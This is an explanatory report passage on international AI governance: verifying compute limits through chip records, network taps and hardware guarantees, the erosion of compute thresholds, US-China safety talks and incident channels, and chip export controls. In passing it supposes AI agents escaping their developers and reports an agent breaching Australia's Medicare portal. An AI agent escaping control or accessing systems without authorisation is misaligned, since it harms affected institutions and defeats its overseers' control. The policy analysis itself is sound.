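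A 10 MW site full of H100s could complete a run of about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban on runs well above that size. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set their strictest limits at 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the lower end of that range, inspectors would have to rely on knowing where the chips are.

### Shavit's scheme for chip records

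Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed way to find out. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) His scheme has five steps:

1. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash, a short string that identifies the data without revealing them.
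2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which includes the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer loads the matching transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there repeats short stretches of the training to confirm that they lead to the saved weights, and then checks whether the run kept the rules.
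5. An international register records who owns each chip, so that no owner can leave chips out of the draw.

The inspectors see the hashes and the verdict, while the weights, data and settings stay secret.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a fraction q of all chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of them holds a usable record with probability g. The chance that s inspections find at least one such record is

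1 − (1 − q × g)^s

In Shavit's example, chips save a record about every ten days and inspectors look at the past month, so g, the chance that inspecting a chip used in the run reveals the run, is about 95%. Smaller runs take more inspections to catch. If 1% of the chips took part, about 240 inspections give a 90% chance of catching the run, but if only 0.01% took part, inspectors need about 24,000 for the same chance.

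Shavit calculated how many inspectors would be needed in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

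Shavit's scheme was far from ready in 2023. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The hardest problem was showing that a transcript is genuine. Researchers had already defeated earlier versions of this kind of check, and Shavit left a provably secure one to future work. The scheme also offered no remedy once someone had trained a forbidden model and copied its weights.

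### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues would rely on more than one method. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts to identify six largely separate sources of evidence, each of which could in principle support all four checks.

| Source of evidence | What inspectors would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and data a chip used | States may distrust the chip's maker |
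| Taps on the network | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work explains all the activity | The analysis has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about violations | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
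| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can find out | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

If each of the six sources had a 50% chance of revealing a violation and all were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at least one revealed it. Several mediocre methods can work well together even if they are not fully independent, and these six probably are not. For example, a government that frightened its engineers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

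For the first three sources, software would analyse the records confidentially, so that inspectors never saw the models or data. Whistleblowers would report privately, and only on a narrow set of matters. The three sources that depend on people need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical sources could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Their methods are also meant for work that uses thousands of chips over several months, which covers the run of 10^25 operations in the earlier table but not the run of 10^24.

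Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could combine such evidence, using a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors confirm enough of the entries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 operations needs about 6.9 million, so inspectors would have to confirm about 68% of the site's work. If the limit were 10^24, they would have to confirm about 97%, and small errors in the register would start to matter.

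Physical limits on the network could reduce this work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. A group could still answer questions in text, which takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, because chips in training exchange enormous numbers of weight corrections. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the equipment but would not need to see the code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

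### Checking a computation without seeing it

Checking rules about how developers use or test a model requires more than counting operations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked whether states could check such rules without revealing secrets. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that algorithms improve quickly, that scattered data centres can train a model almost as well as a single large one, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover.

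In one proposed design, equipment at the developer's data centre produces a hash of each job, including its code and data, when the job runs. The developer later takes the original material to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there confirms that the material matches the hash, then runs the inspectors' tests on it. The inspectors learn only the results. The developer does not learn the tests, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

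Harack and colleagues concluded that in 2025 states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre work, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They expected compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons to stay hard to verify even then. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project were already verifiable, since the partners would see what the project did.

The hashes could come from confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden during a computation and lets the chip prove which code it ran. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The participants could inspect the code together before running it on private data from more than one organisation, without having to reveal their data to each other. Harack believes companies and regulators could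 use this approach at scale today.

He doubts that confidential computing would protect state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand a determined attack by a great power. The participants in the demonstration also wanted it to succeed. The demonstration is good evidence that outsiders can audit a cooperative company, but much weaker evidence that China could audit the United States.

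Separate devices might suit rival states better. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes fitting the network cables of existing data centres with taps that record what passes between machines. The full records stay inside the building, and the inspecting state receives only their hashes. The inspecting state can later demand a random sample, which the data centre's owner enters into a sealed system that releases only an answer in an agreed format. Neither state has to trust a chip the other has made, because each can repeat the calculations on its own processors and compare the results.

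Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months. These are targets for a system that is still being designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on the same problem, describes a method for gathering the raw evidence but does not cover the search for undeclared chips. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists basic engineering questions that were still open, such as whether the optical signal would need boosting after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough taps. Cankaya suggests starting with a pilot at a data centre that only runs finished models.

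Even a working verification system will raise false alarms. If software checked a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, inspectors would get about one false alarm a day. States would soon abandon the agreement if they treated every alarm as cheating, but if they dismissed them all, a state that cheated could pass off its violation as another false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to study common errors beforehand and to agree on stages of investigation.

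A verification system can deter cheating without catching every violation. A state that wants to look compliant will be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds what it would gain by cheating. If a state would gain 10 from cheating and lose 50 if caught, any chance of detection above 20% is enough. This works only if other states actually impose the penalty.

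### Hardware guarantees

The methods so far produce evidence for someone to act on, but a hardware guarantee could also prevent the violation. In the best-known version, engineers place a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. The secure processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or decide which other chips the chip may connect to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers versions built into new hardware or added to existing hardware, and includes a way to count operations across many chips. The owner's code and data can stay private, because outsiders need to learn only whether the chips complied with the rule.

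Estimates of how soon verification hardware could be ready vary. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues thought narrow-purpose devices outside the chip might take as little as several months. They expected new features inside chips to take several years, since manufacturers would have to design the chips, produce them and sell enough to account for a meaningful share of the world's supply. Rivals would also struggle to trust such features, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

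The shorter estimates seem to be best cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which came almost a year and a half after Scher and Thiergart's report, found that on-chip counting of operations, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and hardware enforcement did not yet meet the standard that regulation or a treaty would need.

A device that can stop a forbidden run can also stop a permitted one, so whoever controls it has power over other countries' data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

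### Why compute thresholds lose their force

Laws already use the size of a training run to decide which models need special attention. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. This measure is convenient because developers can estimate it before training starts. But it only measures computation, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount.

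In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers models up to 2023 and leaves out improvements in post-training, so it is only a rough guide to 2026.

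At that rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^25 after four halvings. A training run that now needs 160,000 H100s would then need about 10,000, roughly the number below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Four halvings take 32 months at the central estimate, 20 months at the fastest rate and 56 months at the slowest. With faster chips, the run would need only 10,000 chips sooner in all three cases.

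Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capability, and each reduction would bring in more companies and smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still watch known facilities and track new chips under a lower limit, although at greater cost. Inspectors would first lose the ability to find hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which could be harder than the engineering.

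A limit on pre-training also misses the gains developers now get from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each answer. California's law does count the compute a developer later uses to modify a model, and one draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, but neither restricts how many copies of a finished model a company may run. Cankaya therefore thinks that measuring total compute is not enough and that inspectors must be able to identify individual jobs. That would cover far more of the danger, but it needs the least developed technology and gives inspectors much more to look at.

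Limits are also harder to verify when training is spread over many places. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations. The largest runs in the earlier table are about 8,000 times bigger, so the project does not show that anyone could train a frontier model this way. Scher and Thiergart think that if the technique improves, inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A register of chips helps because it does not depend on where the chips are.

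### What inspectors could do now

Some people think the technical obstacles matter less than they seem. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved training runs would already be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who worked inside laboratories and data centres, questioned employees and examined equipment. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, and that more access can often make up for missing technology.

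But inspectors with that much access could learn a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman believe this problem makes arms control rare. The methods that are ready now reveal the most, and more discreet ones still need development. Governments can make future inspections easier by building AI data centres well away from military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend, and by registering new chips now, since inspectors may later have to find any chip sold without a record.

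Delay would also make an agreement harder to sustain after it began. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier training during which both countries keep adding compute. The more compute a country has, the sooner it could secretly reach the level at which the leader stopped, so the other country has less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation only until the 19th month. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the problem would arise in any pause that did not restrict chip production. Negotiators would have to limit the growth in chips as well, or count on detection improving faster than chips accumulate.

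## What rival states can share: safety research, tests and warnings

Rival states can help each other avoid accidents long before they are ready to accept inspectors. If an accident in one country could ruin both, each government has a selfish reason to want the other's developers to be careful, and perhaps to help them do so.

A safety method protects people only if developers use it, so differential technological development can depend on diplomacy. Suppose an American laboratory learns to control dangerous agents in year 5, while Chinese developers with equally dangerous agents don't work out the method until year 7. Everyone within reach of an escaped Chinese agent stays exposed for two more years. If the Americans share the method in year 5 and the Chinese developers adopt it, that exposure ends two years sooner.

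The earlier example of two developers gives a rough idea of what a rival's safety can be worth. When both go fast, the risk of a disaster that ruins both is 40%, and each has an even chance of winning. Suppose one of them has a method that would lower the risk to 30% if the rival used it too, but the rival would also learn something that helps it compete. Let w be the sharer's chance of winning after it has shared. If losing is as bad as a disaster, sharing is worthwhile when

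(1 − 0.30) × w > (1 − 0.40) × 0.50

which means that w must be above about 43%. Even a state that cannot bear to lose should therefore accept a small drop from 50%. If it values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, it should share as long as w stays above about 29%. All this assumes that the rival's accident would harm both countries. A government has no such reason to prevent an accident that would stay inside its rival's borders, and a ruthless one might welcome the delay.

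### Locks for Soviet warheads

The best-known precedent comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some warheads with permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the code, such as a thief or a disobedient officer, from arming the weapon. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech.

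The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this history in "Keep your enemies safer" (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on his article to explain why the United States could share the basic designs. Both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

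Later locks were harder to share. Engineers buried them deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, and explaining them fully would have revealed something about the warhead and perhaps how to defeat the lock. Ding argues that this kind of complexity is a major obstacle to sharing. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech, but complex safety technology depends on know-how that engineers pick up by working together, and governments seldom allow that without some trust.

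After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States gave Russia armoured blankets and safer railway cars for moving warheads, and weapons scientists from the two countries discussed warhead safety. The United States did not share the locks it uses on its nuclear weapons with China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China came late to nuclear science and was "eager to learn". American and Chinese laboratories began exchanges on nuclear security in the 1990s, but these broke down late in the decade, when American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs.

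Pakistan did not get American locks for its nuclear weapons, but it did get other help guarding them. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on this help, including helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistani officers suspected that the Americans wanted to learn where the weapons were and how to disable them. A state that accepts safety technology from a rival therefore has to trust the rival's motives.

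It is hard to say how much the American disclosure of the 1960s achieved. The Soviet Union did put locks on its own weapons, but its leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers. The case shows that a state can share a safety idea with its main enemy without giving up much, but it does not show that sharing prevented a war.

### Which AI safety work is least risky to share

AI safety methods fall somewhere between the early locks and the later ones. A developer can send code anywhere in seconds, but making a method work on a frontier model may require help from the people who built it. Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation between rivals on four kinds of technical research would advance dangerous AI capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

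| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

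Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rank all four areas. Verification only confirms what a developer has already claimed, so research on it need not reveal how to build a better model. The partners might still have to explain how their chips work, and one could plant a hidden flaw that later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, is a good precedent.

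Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's plan for when to stop training, a common definition of an AI incident, or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what everyone involved already knows. The risk in sharing them is political, since states and companies often push for standards that suit them.

Rival states could share computers and software for safety research, but a computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Sharing evaluations is risky too, because a serious test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons requires expert knowledge of such weapons. Testers also have to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into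 their products. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, especially in several languages.

The ratings are expert judgements about risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation, which matters most for protocols. Protocols look safe because the partners share only what both already know, but that may also limit their benefits. The early locks, by contrast, were worth sharing because the Soviet Union might not have thought of them. Verification looks better if we also consider benefits, since neither the United States nor China can yet check what the other is training.

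### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety far more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

The American and Chinese presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023. In May 2024, officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to it. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say they also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but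 the White House's written account mentioned only human control of the decision.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said in a hopeful commentary that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University collection of specialists' views, called the promise of the new channels for talks uncertain.

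On 20 September, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington, economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). The White House announced the channel on 25 September. By the next day, both governments had said they agreed to it and would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

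The two governments describe the wider talks differently. Washington calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments have reason to fear these dangers, whichever is ahead.

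Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. In the earlier table's terms, talks about when and how thoroughly to test would count as a discussion of protocols, which is fairly safe, while sharing the tests themselves would count as an evaluation project, where more information could leak.

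### What the two governments say about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

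The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its official summary, and that the United States had not yet published one. VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

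| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed | Statements by both governments |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent on 10 November | No matching announcement reported | The prepared text of Bessent's speech |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI must stay under human control, with no reported mention of military decisions | Nothing released after the talks |

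A recent case is some reason for caution about the last row. After the May summit, the White House claimed that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and that they shared the goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. Bessent may be describing the Shenzhen conversation accurately, but China has not publicly committed itself to his version.

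His version is also vague. In the same interview he spoke of "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase would seem to rule out a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, which the second would probably allow. An officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds would also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put some of those limits in writing.

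### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is a modest confidence-building measure that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar channel for AI could let one government tell the other that a company's AI agent has escaped and that no attack is under way.

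A direct line between governments helps only if at least one of them knows what has happened. After the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, almost twelve weeks passed before OpenAI told Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A direct line between the two governments could have shortened only those nine days. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, therefore puts domestic reporting duties first.

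Duties to report AI incidents are still patchy. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency. Since late 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but it wrote those rules mainly for incidents on the operators' own networks. Neither arrangement was designed to warn a foreign government about a runaway AI agent.

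The governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would count as an incident under Triolo's description but not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could overwhelm officials with reports of minor incidents. To avoid this, technical staff could handle ordinary breaches among themselves and governments could reserve urgent calls for serious harm. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

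Someone who can understand the reports has to be on duty. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Before a minister decides that the country is under attack, these staff would have to judge whether an agent is still active, which systems it can reach and how to shut it out.

He also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. If a company's agent broke into a system through an unknown software flaw, a full explanation of the incident would reveal the flaw, and the other government's spies could use it elsewhere. An early warning could list the time of the break-in, the affected systems and the addresses to block, but omit the flaw until someone has fixed it. Companies would also report more readily if neither government could use a warning as grounds for sanctions.

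Even with a well-designed channel, a state may not believe a rival's message. A state that has launched a cyberattack has good reason to call it an accident, so a warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim complains and includes details that help stop the damage. A state may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Exchanging reliable warnings about minor breaches may help, because it gives officials some evidence for judging each other's warnings when a large breach occurs.

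### Leaks, pretence and speed

Cooperation can spread capability as well as safety. In 2015, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing produced "deep residual nets", a method for training much deeper neural networks, which developers around the world adopted. That was ordinary AI research, but safety methods can also make models more useful, as feedback training did. The danger is smallest for published research, which rivals can already read, and greatest for unpublished tests of dangerous abilities and details of how companies protect their model weights. Governments can still exchange general procedures in these areas, or run tests inside a secure system that keeps the questions hidden from the other side.

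Talks may also be a cover for racing. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese officials could point to more evidence in November, when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

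This objection is a strong reason not to treat the talks as a sign that either country will slow down, but a weaker reason to reject the talks themselves. A hotline is useful even between governments that are racing as hard as they can, and a state gives up little if its partner turns out to be insincere. The talks would do harm if politicians cited them as a reason not to regulate. A fair test of sincerity is whether each government makes its own companies report incidents, since that takes some political effort and the channel cannot work without it.

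The hardest objection to answer is that developers may use any gain in safety to move faster, as in the model where a modest safety advance tempts both rivals to use more powerful systems. Something like this happened with the warhead locks. In 1960 members of Congress were alarmed at how loosely the United States controlled its nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also eased the fear that might have led Congress to demand the weapons' removal, and thousands of them stayed in Europe.

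How much sharing safety work speeds up the release of stronger AI depends on what the rivals share. If they share a method for making agents more reliable, a company may use it to release a stronger agent sooner. A company can't use a warning about an escaped agent that way, and a tool for checking a rival's compute mainly makes it easier to agree on limits.

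## Technological lead and deterrence as alternatives to agreement

Exchanging warnings still requires both governments to be willing, and some strategists prefer approaches that depend as little as possible on a rival's consent. One approach is for a state or coalition to get far enough ahead in AI that it can be cautious and negotiate from a position of strength. Another is deterrence, in which states threaten to disrupt any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

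### The case for staying ahead

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should seek a lead in AI by securing its supply chain, developing AI quickly, and delaying its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would face a stronger opponent and miss out on new medicines and economic growth, until they were better off accepting the same offer than competing. The plan would therefore end in a bargain largely on the coalition's terms.

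A technological lead gives a developer time for safety work. A developer that is nine months ahead can spend three months testing a model without losing its lead. AI may also make those months more productive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Amodei's later remark that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If AI made safety research ten times as fast, three months of it would achieve what now takes 30, and the developer would still be six months ahead. This approach requires neither a treaty nor inspections of Chinese data centres.

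American officials make a similar argument about negotiation. In Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a US licence if the centre gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies when the centre's customer is from Macau or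 another listed country, or is a foreign subsidiary of any of these companies.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. The limit equals about 750 H100s, which matches the TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The largest runs of 2025 would have needed about 200 times as many chips, so the rule applies well below the frontier.

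It also covers chips that are already in place. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and a centre that will not provide enough information counts as a red flag. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the US government thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from those countries. American companies are exempt there if they report their shipments every month.

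The same rule removed a control on exports of model weights, which was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced. Keeping American weights out of China therefore depends mainly on the companies' own security.

### The Pax Silica coalition

Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, is the nearest thing to Amodei's coalition. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). On 15 November the United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a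 shared endeavor". They plan to set up working groups and propose five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration does not limit AI development or require signatories to copy the American chip controls.

The coalition includes Qatar and the Emirates, which are monarchies, so it is not a coalition of democracies. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign that day, although A News reported that the US government expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

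The chip rule came out one day after the declaration and affected several of the partners. It put Singapore on the list of five risky destinations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for many shipments to the Emirates and will immediately disrupt the work of Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval. Washington may have good reasons for each of these restrictions, but a coalition built on controls has to police its own members, and members who resent being policed have less reason to stay.

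### How far ahead the United States is

Bessent said in May that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, but he gave no figure. Epoch AI calculated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar estimate of four to seven months, though it covers only open-weight models and hacking. The American lead in published models is thus probably around half a year.

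The lead in the models each side actually possesses could be larger or smaller than the lead in public models. American companies now keep some of their strongest models from the public, which would make it larger. But American agencies claimed in September that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others had extracted billions of tokens from American models, which are useful for distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is also stealing model weights. If he is right, China already has some of the models that the chip controls are supposed to keep it from building, though it would still need chips to run them.

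### How much time chip controls can buy

A simple calculation shows what controls might add. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute for its largest training run as the follower. The follower's compute grows by a factor g each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor a each year. If the follower learns those methods as soon as the leader does, it trails by

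lag in years = ln k ÷ ln(g × a)

Take a = 2.8, the central estimate for language models up to 2023, and suppose that g is 3.

| Leader's advantage in compute (k) | Yearly growth of the follower's compute (g) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 8 months |
| 8 times | 3 times | 12 months |
| 4 times | None | 16 months |

Doubling the leader's compute advantage adds only about four months to the lag. Stopping the follower's compute from growing adds more, and the lag would then keep lengthening as long as the leader's compute grew. By this reasoning, closing off access to rented chips is a sensible aim, because renting was one way for Chinese companies to keep increasing their compute. Distillation would shorten every lag in the table.

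There is some evidence that the export controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls, which also give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Enforcement has also been uneven. Critics accuse the Commerce Department of ignoring smuggling, and when reporters asked Bessent in May whether Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese firms, he said there had been "a lot of back and forth".

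### Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

A technological lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for that purpose. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The United States began its bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, its intelligence officers had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued at full speed, partly because the war with Japan was still going on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, and almost none of his colleagues followed.

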